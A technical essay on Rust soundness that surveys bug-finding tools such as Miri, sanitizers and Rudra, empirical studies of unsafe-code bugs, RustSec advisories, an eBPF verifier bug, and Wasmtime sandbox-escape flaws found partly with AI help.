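The test executes every line of the function, so a coverage tool would report 100%. But `checksum(&d, 4)` is also valid safe code, and it reads a byte past the end of the array. Miri would report the error if a test made that call, but the author probably didn't write such a test, because they think of `len` as the length of the data. If the same person or AI model writes a function and its tests, a case missing from one is likely to be missing from the other.

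Two research tools, SyRust and Crabtree, generate programs that call a library in ways the compiler accepts, then run them in Miri. According to Jung and colleagues, both found new bugs. When Miri finds no errors, testing these extra callers makes that result better evidence that the library is sound, but no generator can produce every possible caller.

Schedules have the same problem. Miri has a mode that runs a program with 64 different seeds by default. If the runs are independent, they have about a 96% chance of triggering a bug that appears in 5% of executions, like the one in the lock, but only about a 6% chance of triggering one that appears in 1 in 1,000.

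Miri also never produces some outcomes that Rust allows. Suppose one thread writes 1 to `x` and then 2 to `y`, while another writes 1 to `y` and then 2 to `x`. With the weaker kinds of atomic write, both variables may end up as 1. Miri carries out all writes in a single order, so it can't produce that result and would miss a bug that depended on it. Jung's post describes work on combining Miri with GenMC, a tool that goes through every possible execution of a concurrent program whose loops are bounded. At the end of 2025, this combination was slow and highly experimental, and it would still cover only the inputs that the tests provide.

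### Speed and hardware

Jung and colleagues measured Miri's speed with a short program that fills an array with numbers and adds 1 to each. Miri took about 3,000 times as long as unoptimised machine code on the smallest array and about 7,000 times as long on the largest. At that rate, a test that normally takes a tenth of a second would take 5 to 12 minutes, so programmers often reduce the number of repetitions in long tests before running them in Miri. Miri is also too slow for most fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and is one of the better ways to find an input that nobody thought of.

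Some behaviour depends on the processor. Miri can imitate processors that use 32-bit pointers or store the bytes of a number in the opposite order, so a programmer can test for both on an ordinary laptop. It also supports many of Intel's special instructions for processing several numbers at once. It can't check most programs that contain assembly code, which is written directly in a processor's own instructions. Miri can also miss a misaligned pointer if it happens to land on a suitable address during that run. An optional stricter mode addresses this but raises some false alarms.

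### Sanitizers

C and C++ programmers have long used sanitizers, which add checks to a program as it compiles. AddressSanitizer checks for accesses outside a block of memory or to freed memory, MemorySanitizer for uses of uninitialised memory, and ThreadSanitizer for data races. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer covers various other operations that C leaves undefined. These sanitizers slow a program by a factor of less than ten. They work on LLVM IR, a lower-level form of code that the Rust compiler and many C compilers share, so they can follow an error between Rust and C code.

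Sanitizers miss some bugs because LLVM IR lacks some of the information that Rust's rules depend on. According to *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), they do not check whether Rust values are valid or whether references obey the aliasing rules. The translation can also turn a faulty Rust program into LLVM IR with nothing wrong in it. Such a program runs correctly for now, but a later compiler may translate it differently. Programmers also cannot turn on all the sanitizers at once, and *Crustify* (2026), a paper on using AI models to write safe Rust interfaces to C libraries, notes that MemorySanitizer needs its checks in the whole program, including every library.

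Valgrind, an older tool, adds its checks to the finished machine code, so nobody has to recompile anything. But by then the compiler has discarded even more of the evidence.

| Tool | What it runs | Typical slowdown | Checks C code | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miri | Rust's intermediate code | 3,000 to 7,000 times in one benchmark | No | Foreign code |
| Sanitizers | Compiled code with added checks | Under 10 times | Yes | Rust's own rules |
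| Valgrind | Ordinary machine code | 20 to 50 times | Yes | Faults hidden by compilation |

None of these tools can find violations of Rust's aliasing rules inside C functions. This matters because calling C is one of the main reasons for writing unsafe code.

### Undefined behaviour across the foreign boundary

McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich (2024), in *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries*, built MiriLLI to look for such faults. The tool joins Miri to LLI, an interpreter for LLVM IR. When a Rust program calls a C function, Miri passes the arguments to LLI, which executes the function. LLI sends every memory access back to Miri, so Miri's checks apply to both the Rust and the C code. Miri treats pointers in the C code as Rust raw pointers.

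The team started with all 125,804 libraries in the registry in September 2023 and found 9,130 tests, from 957 libraries, that called a foreign function MiriLLI could run. Of these tests, 61% still stopped at an unsupported operation, 10% timed out, 19% passed and about 9% showed a possible bug. After removing duplicates, the researchers investigated 394 errors by hand, some of them false alarms, and identified 46 bugs in 37 libraries. Nine of the bugs were memory leaks, which waste memory but are not undefined behaviour.

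Half of the bugs were detected in the C code, but 34 of the 46 needed a fix in Rust. Often the Rust wrapper had failed to ensure something that the C function assumed. One wrapper around an encryption library resembles `checksum`. The wrapper's caller supplies two arrays and a separate key size, and nothing checks that they match. McCormack and colleagues did not propose a fix, because it could have required major changes to the interface.

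The most widely used library with a bug was `flate2`, a compression library that the Rust project maintains. It averaged more than 130,000 downloads a day. Its Rust code passed an exclusive reference to a data structure to C code, which kept a copy of the pointer. The Rust code later created a new exclusive reference to the same structure and wrote through it. Under Tree Borrows, that write invalidated the copy, which the C code then used. Neither the C code nor the Rust code looked unusual. The fix was to use one raw pointer for every access.

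It is unclear how much harm these bugs did. As of December 2024, maintainers had confirmed and fixed 28 of them and had identified none as a security vulnerability. The team did not test whether any of them changed what the compiled programs did. The number of violations also depends heavily on the aliasing model. Of the 90 tests that violated Stacked Borrows in foreign code, 59 showed no violation of Tree Borrows, mostly because Tree Borrows is more lenient about moving a pointer along an array.

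Miri can now call compiled C code and trace which memory the code touches, though this is experimental and the C code runs without checks.

### BorrowSanitizer

McCormack is now leading work on BorrowSanitizer, which is meant to combine a sanitizer's reach with Miri's aliasing checks. According to the Rust Project's *BorrowSanitizer* plan, a modified Rust compiler marks each place where a program creates or updates a reference. A step in LLVM then turns these marks into calls that attach a record to each pointer of where it came from and what it may access. The program checks this record before it uses memory. BorrowSanitizer looks for Tree Borrows violations, out-of-bounds accesses and uses of freed memory, both in Rust and in C code built into the same program.

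The 2026 plan for BorrowSanitizer was to match Miri's ability to find aliasing violations and to run faster. The speed goal is doubtful. Early in the year, a Rust project update reported that BorrowSanitizer was somewhat faster than Miri on one test case, but still in the same category as Miri when compared with other sanitizers. As of May, BorrowSanitizer's benchmark page gave timings with the checks inserted but inactive, and warned that full checking would be "orders of magnitude worse". If that remains true, the tool will help with foreign code but much less with fuzzing. *Crustify* already uses BorrowSanitizer alongside Miri and the other sanitizers to reproduce flaws, though the paper, from November 2026, describes BorrowSanitizer as still under development.

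### How developers use Miri

A checker only helps if programmers run it. *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust for Interoperation* (McCormack, Dougan and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 developers who regularly wrote unsafe code and a later survey of 160 people who had worked with it in some way. Miri was the most popular bug-finding tool in the survey. About 61% had used it, while 44% had used Valgrind and 26% had used AddressSanitizer. Only ten people had used tools based on formal methods.

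Of the 98 respondents who had tried Miri, 56% ran their tests in it only sometimes or never, and 62% said its limits had deterred them. The most common complaint was the lack of support for foreign functions (43%), followed by slow speed (26%) and the lack of support for assembly code (19%). Most respondents did not routinely review other people's code either, and 88% audited the unsafe code in their dependencies only sometimes or never.

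The answers date from 2023, and Miri has improved since then. But McCormack and colleagues recruited mainly through Rust forums and a Rust newsletter, and they expect their results to reflect the best case. Programmers who don't follow those forums or newsletters probably test less.

One interviewee worked on a JIT, a program that generates machine code while it runs. The team had never tried Miri because they reasoned that "Miri can't run JIT code, so therefore it's useless". Then someone found a vulnerability in the program, caused by a violation of Rust's aliasing rules. The team ran Miri on the tests that did not need foreign functions and found that it would have caught the vulnerability.

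## Soundness bugs found in human-written Rust

The JIT vulnerability was a single case. Other researchers have collected hundreds of reported bugs or scanned most of the public registry for new ones. Their results give a rough idea of how often people get unsafe code wrong and which mistakes they make. The main studies date from 2020 and 2021, but programmers are still making the same mistakes in 2026.

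### Two collections of reported bugs

For *Understanding Memory and Thread Safety Practices and Issues in Real-World Rust Programs* (2020), Qin, Chen and colleagues studied a browser engine, two operating systems, a database, a blockchain client and five popular libraries. They searched the records of code changes for terms such as "use-after-free" and "deadlock", and added the Rust entries from two public databases of security flaws. At least two people examined each bug. The final set contained 70 memory-safety bugs and 100 thread-safety bugs.

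For each memory-safety bug, the team recorded which code the programmers changed to fix it and where the symptom appeared.

| Fix in | Symptom in | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe code | Unsafe code | 31 |
| Unsafe code | Unsafe code | 23 |
| Unsafe code | Safe code | 15 |
| Safe code | Safe code | 1 |

The one bug that involved no unsafe code came from a very early version of Rust, and today's compiler rejects it. In the 31 bugs in the first row, as in Jung's `evil` method, the unsafe code did what its author intended but received bad data from safe code. Most of the buffer overflows (17 of 21) happened this way, with safe code miscalculating a size or an index that unsafe code then used.

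Most of the use-after-free bugs came from clean-up code that the compiler inserts and the programmer never sees. In one, a function put data in a temporary object, took a pointer to it and passed the pointer to C. Rust freed the object at the end of the expression that created it, before the C function used it. The fix was to store the object in a named variable, which kept it alive until after the call.

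The thread-safety bugs are less informative about soundness. By the paper's counts for each project, 59 of the 100 involved threads blocking each other, all in safe code. Rust's definition of "safe" allows deadlocks, so these 59 were not soundness bugs.

Qin and colleagues also read 850 uses of unsafe code, including 650 safe functions with unsafe code inside them. In the standard library, 58% of the sampled functions did not explicitly check the conditions their unsafe code needed, and relied on receiving correct data. This is often fine, but the team judged that 19 of the 650 functions, about 3%, did not properly contain their unsafe code.

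One of the 19 was a queue whose `peek` method returned a reference to the first item and whose `pop` method removed that item. Both methods needed only a shared reference to the queue, so the compiler let a caller peek, pop and then use the reference to an item that no longer existed. If `pop` required an exclusive reference, the borrow checker would reject that sequence. None of the 19 had caused a known bug in the programs studied.

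In *Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied a larger set of 186 bug reports. The set included every Rust memory-safety bug that then had a CVE (an entry in the main public catalogue of security flaws). All but one of the bugs required unsafe code, and the exception was a compiler bug. The researchers considered many of the bugs "mild", meaning that a library was unsound but perhaps no program had ever misused it.

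Both teams started from bugs that someone had already noticed and reported, so they could not tell how many remained.

### Scanning the registry

In *RUDRA*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2021) searched for unreported soundness bugs using Rudra, a tool that examines source code without running it. They ran it on all 43,000 packages in the Rust registry as of July 2020, which took 6.5 hours on one 32-core machine. Rudra could analyze about 33,000 of the packages. Most of the rest did not compile with the version of Rust it used.

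Rudra found 264 new memory-safety bugs in 145 packages, which led to 76 CVEs and 112 advisories in RustSec, the Rust community's database of security notices. As of September 2021, these bugs made up 51.6% of all memory-safety bugs reported to RustSec since 2016. The bugs Rudra found had gone unnoticed for more than three years on average. Two were in the standard library, one in the compiler, and one in the official `futures` library, so experts had written and reviewed that code.

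The tool raises many false alarms. On its strictest setting, about half of its reports were real bugs. On its loosest, the share was 16% for one of its two checks and 26% for the other. The team could tolerate this because most false alarms took seconds to dismiss. They reviewed all 2,390 reports in roughly 16 hours, at about 150 an hour.

Bae and colleagues also ran the existing tests of six affected packages in Miri, which found none of the nine bugs Rudra had found in them. In a similar comparison, fuzzers found none of eight bugs. The faulty functions were generic, meaning they work with any type the caller chooses, and the tests tried them only with well-behaved types. For example, one fuzzer tested a function that gave uninitialised memory to the caller's code, but the code the fuzzer supplied never read that memory.

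Bae and colleagues put the number of functions that encapsulate unsafe code at about 330,000, and Rudra's check of such functions found 122 of the new bugs, or about 1 for every 2,700 functions. Qin and colleagues found problems in about 1 in 34 (3%) of the functions they read. The samples were different, and Qin's team counted weaknesses that might never cause trouble. But Rudra detects only a few patterns and cannot follow a problem from one function into another, so its rate is a minimum. The 3% rate is probably the better human baseline for AI-written code, although it is based on 19 cases and one team's judgement.

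### A panic in the middle of an update

Rudra looks for three patterns. The first involves a panic, Rust's response to an error that a program cannot recover from locally, such as indexing past the end of an array. By default, Rust then unwinds, which means it works back through the functions that were running and cleans up their variables. This releases memory and locks, so the rest of the program can continue.

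Unwinding is dangerous if unsafe code has temporarily broken an invariant. The function below replaces a value with a new one calculated from it. It is based on an example in the Rudra paper, with one safeguard removed.

```rust
pub fn replace_with<T, F>(val: &mut T, replace: F)
where
    F: FnOnce(T) -> T,
{
    unsafe {
        let old = std::ptr::read(val);  // A: two owners
        let new = replace(old);         // B: runs the caller's code
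        std::ptr::write(val, new);      // C: one owner again
    }
}

fn main() {
    let mut numbers = vec![1, 2, 3];
    replace_with(&mut numbers, |_old| panic!());
}
```

Suppose the elements of `numbers` are in a block of memory at address 1000. Line A copies the `Vec` (its pointer, capacity and length) but not the block. `numbers` and `old` now both contain the address 1000, and each would free that block during clean-up. Line A therefore breaks the invariant, which Rust relies on, that every value has exactly one owner.

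If `replace` returns normally, no harm is done. The caller's function has taken responsibility for the old value, and line C overwrites `numbers` without freeing anything. But here the caller's function panics:

| Step | What happens | Block at address 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Line A | `old` becomes a second owner | in use, two owners |
| Line B | the caller's function receives `old` and panics | in use, two owners |
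| Unwinding | clean-up of `_old` in the caller's function | freed |
| Unwinding | line C never runs | freed |
| Unwinding | clean-up of `numbers` in `main` | freed again |

If the program allocates the block to something else between the two frees, the second free releases memory that is still in use. `main` contains no unsafe code, so `replace_with` is unsound. A reviewer could easily miss the fault because the compiler adds the path from line B to the clean-up code, and nothing in the source shows it.

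The real function, in a package called `few`, is safe. It creates a guard object before line A and discards it after line C without running its clean-up code. If the caller's function panics, the guard's clean-up code runs and stops the whole program before the second free. Rudra reported the function anyway because it did not analyze the guard's code.

A panic can also leave data half-updated without causing a double free. The standard library's `String::retain` keeps only the characters that the caller's function accepts, moving them left to fill the gaps. Rust strings must be valid UTF-8, which encodes `è` as two bytes. In Bae and colleagues' demonstration, the string is `0è0`, and the caller's function rejects the first character, accepts the second and panics at the third. The string's four bytes start as `30 C3 A8 30`. Moving `è` one byte to the left gives `C3 A8 A8 30`, and the panic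 then prevents `retain` from shortening the string. The third byte is now the second half of an `è` with no first half, so the string is not valid UTF-8.

The two-line fix makes `retain` set the string's length to zero before it starts and to the correct value at the end, so a panic leaves an empty string. This follows from Jung's rule that unsafe code may break an invariant only if it restores the invariant before safe code can see the data. The caller's function is safe code that runs in the middle of the operation, and if it panics, `retain` exits early.

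### Trusting the caller's code

A sound generic function must also cope with a caller's function that returns normally but gives a wrong result. A sorting function, for instance, takes a comparison function from the caller. If the comparison is inconsistent, a C++ program can crash, and the fault is the caller's. In Rust, the result may be in the wrong order, but the sort must not cause undefined behaviour.

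The standard library's `join` function, which combines several pieces of text with a separator between them, had a soundness bug. It read each piece's contents twice, first to work out how much memory to reserve and then to copy the text. Bae and colleagues wrote a type that returns `123456` on the first read and `0` on the second. With three such pieces and a hyphen as the separator, `join` reserved 20 bytes, wrote 5, and then marked all 20 as initialised. The caller received a string with 15 bytes of whatever was in memory before.

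The compiler accepts that type, though no sensible programmer would write it on purpose. The second request was inside a macro (shorthand that the compiler expands into code), where it was hard for reviewers to see. After the fix, `join` sets the length to the number of bytes it has actually written.

Rudra finds both this pattern and the panic bugs with one rule. It looks for unsafe operations that could leave data in an invalid state, such as copying a value without moving it, followed by a call to a function whose code depends on the caller's choice of type. It then assumes the function might panic or misbehave. This assumption would be unreasonable in C, where a library may require callers to use it correctly, but in Rust it follows from the definition of soundness.

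### Wrong claims about threads

The remaining 142 of Rudra's new bugs were in declarations that a type is safe to send between threads (`Send`) or share between them (`Sync`). The compiler cannot infer either property for a type that contains raw pointers, so the programmer has to declare it. The right condition for a generic type depends on what its methods let callers do with the data inside. Experts can easily get this condition wrong, as they did with `MutexGuard`.

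The `futures` library had a similar bug. After a caller locks some data, `MappedMutexGuard` gives access to whatever the caller's function returns, which can be part of that data or something else. The library checked that the original data was safe to use from several threads, but didn't check the returned value. A caller could therefore lock harmless data, return an `Rc`, and share it between threads, even though an `Rc`'s reference count is not safe to change from two threads at once.

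The missing condition was a few words long, and the method that made it necessary was in another part of the file. These declarations can also become false later if someone adds a method that exposes the data in a new way, even if that method contains no unsafe code. Rudra's second check compares each declaration with the type's public methods to see whether a condition seems to be missing.

### How developers reason about encapsulation

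Many of these bugs depend on conditions that nobody wrote down. *Characterizing Unsafe Code Encapsulation In Real-world Rust Systems* (Rao, Yang and Xu, 2024) later measured how common this is in four operating systems written in Rust. The study divided the code into units small enough to audit, each containing a safe function, the unsafe function it calls, and any constructors involved (functions that create a value of a given type). About 58% of the units involved a method, and therefore at least one constructor, so a reviewer could not judge them from the two functions alone.

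The reviewer would also need to know what each unsafe function requires. In the company-developed system Asterinas, 31% of the unsafe functions had no comment stating their safety conditions. In the other three systems, 87% lacked one. One of those three, the teaching system rCore, had no such comment on any of its 98 unsafe functions.

Rao and colleagues also point out that code can bypass a type's constructors. In the Aero operating system, the type for physical memory addresses has a safe constructor that checks the address and an unsafe one that leaves the check to the caller. Code in the same module can skip both by writing the type's name followed by a number in parentheses, and the compiler does not require the word `unsafe`. These are weaknesses rather than confirmed bugs, but they remove information that a reviewer needs to find a bug.

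Interviews help explain why programmers leave these gaps. For *I wouldn’t want my unsafe code to run my pacemaker* (2023), Höltervennhoff, Klostermeyer and colleagues interviewed 26 experienced Rust developers between October 2021 and August 2022. They recruited most of the developers on GitHub by inviting people who had added unsafe code to well-known projects. The developers tried to use unsafe code sparingly and carefully, but some had misconceptions about it, others were tired of the tools, and few had any security policy for it. The researchers concluded that the developers underestimated the risks.

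The developers in the study by McCormack and colleagues also wanted unsafe code to be minimal, well documented and hidden behind a safe interface, and most said they would avoid it if they could. But they justified their decisions with ad hoc reasoning. One used unsafe code to speed up a program and then "wrap that in some sort of safer, larger abstraction". Another found it simpler to allocate memory directly than to use the existing tools. Some designs were hard to encapsulate, especially when C and Rust code shared access to the same data.

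Both studies depend on what developers reported about themselves, so they may overstate how careful people are.

### The newest advisories

RustSec's *Advisories with keyword 'memory-safety'* lists 23 entries dated 2026, up to the start of December. Of these, 16 involve panics, and eight of those have titles that mention a panic in `Drop`, the clean-up code that a type's author can write. When a container removes its elements, it runs each element's `Drop`, which is the caller's code, like the function passed to `replace_with`. If `Drop` panics before the container has recorded the removal, the container's own clean-up code may drop the same elements again.

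One of the libraries, `stack_dst`, received an advisory in 2021 for a panic bug in one method and a second advisory in August 2026 for different methods, which nobody had fixed along with the first.

These 23 entries are far from a full count, because the keyword is optional. The main RustSec list is much longer, and its numbering for 2026 had reached 623 by 30 November, but it includes abandoned packages, malicious packages and flaws unrelated to memory. Of the 169 entries dated 9 to 30 November, RustSec labels only 15 as unsoundness. Nine of those are for one library, `heapless`, and appeared on the same day.

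All three of Rudra's patterns recur in that month's entries. `heapless` could have undefined behaviour if an element's `Drop` panicked. The Rust wrapper for OpenSSL used lengths returned by the caller's functions without checking them. The string library `hipstr` allowed strings containing an `Rc` to move between threads. Bae's standard library report from the same month describes more examples.

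The number of advisories depends heavily on who is looking for bugs. In RustSec's *Advisories in category 'memory-corruption'*, 15 of the 17 entries dated 30 January 2021 concern data that threads could wrongly share or exchange. They appeared together because Bae and colleagues were reporting what Rudra had found, not because Rust programmers had suddenly made more mistakes. Likewise, 14 of the 16 panic advisories from 2026 appeared within six weeks in August and September, so somebody was probably searching for that kind of bug.

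### Comparing Rust with C and C++

People often compare languages by counting their CVEs. Herb Sutter, a leading figure in the development of C++, does so in ACCU's *C++ Safety, In Context* (2024), comparing Rust's 6 CVEs for the year so far with the total for C and C++. He argues that every language has some CVEs, and that C++ would be safe enough with 90% to 98% fewer of the main kinds of memory error.

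Such comparisons are problematic because the languages have different rules about who is at fault. Bae and colleagues give the example of `printf`, C's function for printing text. If a program passes it a bad pointer and crashes, the program is at fault. Rust's equivalent, `println!`, must never crash in this way, whatever a safe caller does, and if it did, the library would be at fault. The `checksum` function described earlier takes an array and a separate length, which is normal in C, but in Rust it would deserve a RustSec advisory even if every existing caller passed the right length.

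A Rust advisory may therefore record a mistake that a caller could make, while a CVE for a C library usually records a bug in the library itself. By Rust's standard, much of C's standard library would be "unsound", and counting only bugs that affected real programs would remove many Rust entries. Raw totals also don't account for the amount of code in each language.

RustSec labels some entries as unsoundness and others as vulnerabilities, but not consistently. Of the 16 panic advisories, the eight from August are all labelled unsoundness and the eight from September are all labelled vulnerabilities, though the faults look much the same. A count of vulnerabilities alone would include the September advisories and miss the August ones.

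The strict rule makes it easier to agree on what counts as a bug. Bae and colleagues reported hundreds of bugs, and no developer replied that the behaviour was intended. In C or C++, someone reporting a bug often has to find out first whether the maintainers consider it one.

Bugs that seem mild can also become serious when the caller is hostile. Tock, an operating system for small devices, uses Rust's guarantees to stop untrusted drivers from accessing each other's memory. The standard library's `Zip` iterator, which goes through two sequences in step, had a bug that might not have troubled an ordinary program in years of use. Bae and colleagues used it to write, in about an hour, a Tock driver that could read and change other drivers' private memory.

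Data from real products avoid some of these problems, because the companies count flaws in their own software by their own standard. Gaynor collected such figures in *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security* in 2020. Memory errors made up 66% of the vulnerabilities that Apple fixed in iOS 12, 72% of those in macOS Mojave, and about 70% of the serious security bugs in Chrome. These are shares rather than rates, and they don't show how many bugs the same software would have had in Rust. Mozilla estimated that for the Firefox component that styles web pages, 51 of its past security bugs, or 74%, would not have occurred if it had been in Rust from the start.

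That estimate supports using Rust and is compatible with all of Rudra's findings. A language can prevent most memory errors and still leave the rest concentrated in a small amount of code, where experts make mistakes that reviewers overlook for years.

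## When sandboxes, verifiers and monitors rest on unsafe code

One such mistake can be enough to defeat a sandbox, because an attacker can search for it and write a program that exploits it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and AI models found many faults in software that confines other programs. Some were in unsafe code, and others were in code that decides whether a program is safe to run or translates it into machine code. A fault in the deciding or translating code can break the guarantee of confinement even if that code follows all the rules of its own language.

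### How the eBPF verifier bounds a number

eBPF lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to trace what it does, process network traffic or enforce security rules. A bad program there could crash or take over the machine, so the eBPF verifier checks each one before the kernel agrees to run it. The kernel does not repeat these checks while the program runs, as Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025) explain in *eBPF Misbehavior Detection*. If the verifier accepts an unsafe program by mistake, the kernel runs it anyway.

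The verifier steps through the paths a program could take, one instruction at a time. It can't know which numbers the program will receive, so it records the lowest and highest value that each number could have. Suppose a program has an array of 11 four-byte integers, 44 bytes in all, and reads a number *x* from outside. At first *x* could be anything from 0 to 4,294,967,295. In a branch that runs only if *x* is less than 11, the verifier narrows the range to 0–10. Element *x* occupies bytes 4*x* to 4*x* + 3 of the array, so the access is in bounds if

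4 × (highest possible *x*) + 4 ≤ 44

The highest possible value is 10, which makes the left side exactly 44, and the verifier accepts the access.

Now suppose the program adds 5 to *x* and uses the result, *y*, as the index. Suppose also that the verifier has a bug, invented for this example, in its rule for addition. The rule raises the lower bound but leaves the upper bound unchanged.

| Step | Correct range | Range with the bug |
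|---|---|---|
| read *x* | 0 to 4,294,967,295 | 0 to 4,294,967,295 |
| inside the branch for *x* < 11 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| *y* = *x* + 5 | 5 to 15 | 5 to 10 |
| write to element *y* | 4 × 15 + 4 = 64, so reject | 4 × 10 + 4 = 44, so accept |

If *x* is 8, *y* is 13, and the program writes to bytes 52 to 55 of a 44-byte array. The verifier applied a correct test to a wrong number, much as `get` did after `evil` changed the length of Jung's `Vec`.

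The invariant is that the recorded range includes every value the number can have. A range that is too wide only makes the verifier reject some safe programs, but one that is too narrow can let a program write to kernel memory that doesn't belong to it.

### What Veritas and SpecCheck found

Real verifier bugs can be harder to spot than a wrong sum. To save time, the verifier skips the rest of a path if it has already checked the same instructions from a starting state that covers the current one. This is valid only if the comparison of the two states includes everything the remaining instructions depend on.

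Lyu and colleagues found a bug in the kernel's eBPF verifier that let an unsafe program through. Two paths through the program joined, and the program then used a stored number as an offset from a pointer to an eight-byte block. The number was 0 on one path, which was safe, but could be anything on the other. The verifier left that number out when it compared the two states, so it treated them as equal and never checked the second path. A user with permission to load eBPF programs, but without full control of the machine, could have used the bug to write anywhere in the kernel and gain full control. The kernel's developers have fixed it.

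The team found this bug with Veritas, a fuzzer that generates small eBPF programs, and SpecCheck, which independently checks whether each program is safe. Earlier fuzzers mostly relied on visible symptoms, such as a memory error or a number outside its recorded range. SpecCheck instead uses a written rule for each instruction that states what must be true before it runs and what is true afterwards. It translates the test program into Dafny, a language for machine-checked proofs, and an automatic solver checks whether every condition holds. If SpecCheck and the kernel's verifier give different results for the same program, one of them is wrong.

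Writing the verifier's safety rules took about nine weeks of an engineer's time, partly because the kernel had no formal document of them. Lyu and colleagues describe them as something like folklore, scattered across mailing lists, code comments and tests.

Over three months of intermittent running, Veritas uncovered 15 bugs:

- In three, the verifier accepted unsafe programs. Besides the skipped path, a missing type check let a program hang the kernel, and a wrongly marked piece of memory let one read part of a secret kernel address.
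- In nine, it rejected safe programs. One of these cost a developer hours of work on an access to an 11-element array that was correct all along. The verifier had lost track of the range when the number passed through memory.
- In one, it allowed pointless but harmless uses of certain instructions.
- The last two were a memory error and undefined behaviour in the verifier's own C code, which sanitizers caught.

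Rust would probably have prevented only the last two. The other 13 were errors in the rules or in how the verifier applied them, which a programmer could also make in entirely safe Rust.

SpecCheck raised no false alarms and recognised all 14 bugs in a set that earlier fuzzers had found. It is slow, though, at about 24 programs a second on a 224-core server, compared with 700 for one of the older fuzzers. It covers only 50 of the 455 kernel functions that eBPF programs can call, and the tests reached 32% of the verifier's branches, so the count of 15 is a minimum.

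### Rust's type rules as the barrier

Some systems that run other people's extensions have no separate verifier. They require the extensions to be written in Rust and rely on the Rust compiler's checks for security. In *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems*, Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues (2026) examined seven research systems that rely on Rust this way. They broke the guarantees of all seven with code that contained no `unsafe` at the top level and, as far as they could tell, caused no undefined behaviour.

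One of the seven is RedLeaf, an experimental operating system that divides its kernel into subsystems and aims to recover when one of them crashes. A subsystem can receive data either by taking ownership of it or through a shared reference, which ordinarily allows only reading. RedLeaf's designers reasoned that a crashed subsystem could have damaged only the data it owned, so the kernel would not need to repair anything else.

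`RefCell` and `Mutex` exist to allow writing through a shared reference, and RedLeaf doesn't ban them from shared data, although it bans raw pointers. Tiffany and colleagues wrote a replacement scheduler, the subsystem that picks which thread runs next, and put the list of waiting threads in a `RefCell`. If this scheduler takes a thread off the list and then crashes, RedLeaf doesn't put the thread back, and the thread never runs again. Recovery fails because it depends on the invariant that nobody changes data through a shared reference, which `RefCell` breaks. A soundness proof would not have helped, since the RustBelt team had one for `RefCell`.

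Sesame, which some of the same researchers built, protects private data in web applications. It stores each sensitive value and its privacy policy as private fields of a container, so the application should be able to reach the value only through functions that check the policy. To test this, the team wrote a library that converts values of any type to text, using unsafe code to read their private fields. With this library, a homework-submission site printed a student's answer in its log, although the policy forbade logging. Miri didn't flag this, because reading a valid private field isn't undefined behaviour.

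Tiffany and colleagues call such rules incidental properties. Code written entirely in safe Rust always obeys them, but unsafe code can break them and still be sound. Rust guarantees only the absence of undefined behaviour, while RedLeaf and Sesame rely on private fields staying private or shared data staying unchanged.

Banning unsafe code from an extension and everything it uses would solve the problem, but few real programs would qualify. The paper cites an earlier study in which more than half of the 500 most-used Rust packages called unsafe code, even without counting the standard library. Checking only the extension's own source is not enough. Rex, a Rust-based alternative to eBPF, forbids unsafe code and certain leak-prone functions in the extension itself, but a library the extension uses can still call those functions and leak kernel resources.

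The team proposes Sniffer, a tool that reports only the unsafe operations that could break a named property. The homework site and its libraries contained 33,735 unsafe regions, of which 9,982 were reachable from the page that accepts submissions. Sniffer flagged 12 calls, few enough for a developer to read them all. One was the real leak and the other 11 were false alarms. This works only if the developer is honest and careful, so a service that runs code from strangers can't leave the final judgement to them. The researchers built the violations themselves, so their results show that these guarantees can fail, but not how often they do.

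### Sandboxes that compile code

WebAssembly is a compact format for programs that a browser or server can run without trusting them. Wasmtime, a runtime written mostly in Rust, runs them outside browsers, and the cloud company Fastly uses it to run its customers' code. A WebAssembly program should be able to use only its own memory and the functions that the host gives it, and should be able to jump only to approved places in the code.

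Wasmtime's developers take more precautions than most. According to the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), they test all of the project's unsafe code with Miri, fuzz it continuously and have formally verified parts of Cranelift, its default compiler. The same post announced 12 security flaws, two of them critical sandbox escapes. AI models had helped the team find 11 of the 12.

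Six of those 11 were in Cranelift or in Winch, a newer compiler that users can choose instead. The Rust compiler checks Cranelift's source, but the machine code that Cranelift produces is only data to Rust, so neither the borrow checker nor Miri checks it. Further critical flaws followed in October and December.

| Flaw in 2026 | Invariant that failed |
|---|---|
| April, Cranelift on ARM64 processors | The address that the program checks is the address it then uses |
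| October, Cranelift on all processors | Every value in a function keeps its own number inside the compiler |
| October, Cranelift on ARM64 | A jump from a table of targets goes to one of those targets |
| October, runtime | A function that the guest supplies has the result type that the host expects |
| December, Cranelift | The distance of a jump fits in the space reserved for it |

Each flaw threatened the guarantee that a WebAssembly program cannot affect anything outside its sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) describes the April flaw in Cranelift, which calculated one address for the bounds check and a different one for the access, so a guest could pass the check and then read or write the host's memory. Exploiting it required an unusual configuration, with 64-bit memory turned on and protections against a type of processor attack turned off. OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026) reports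 that the other critical flaw in April, in Winch, could also let a guest reach host memory.

stack.watch's *Wasmtime Bytecodealliance Wasmtime*, a list of the project's advisories, explains the October flaws. The one that affected all processors came from storing a number in too little space. With room for only four binary digits, for example, a compiler would store 17 as 1 and confuse the two values. Losing the top digits of a number in this way is not undefined behaviour in Rust, so the compiler could have been perfectly sound while it produced code that was not. The December flaw, which OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) lists with a severity of 9.8 out of 10, is also an overflow.

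Verification had covered an older version of the rules that caused the April bug. Wasmtime 32 introduced the bug, and nobody had updated the formal model to match. When the team updated it, the verifier flagged the same bug that the AI search had found. As with the proof for `Arc`, the mathematics was fine but did not describe the code that people ran. Wasmtime also had no continuous fuzzing on ARM64, where both critical April flaws were.

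The critical April flaws did not affect users of Cranelift on ordinary Intel and AMD processors. The Bytecode Alliance noted this as good news, since Cranelift on those processors gets the most scrutiny. One of the October flaws did affect these users if they were running a version older than 43. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that the maintainers knew of no attacks using either of the October Cranelift flaws.

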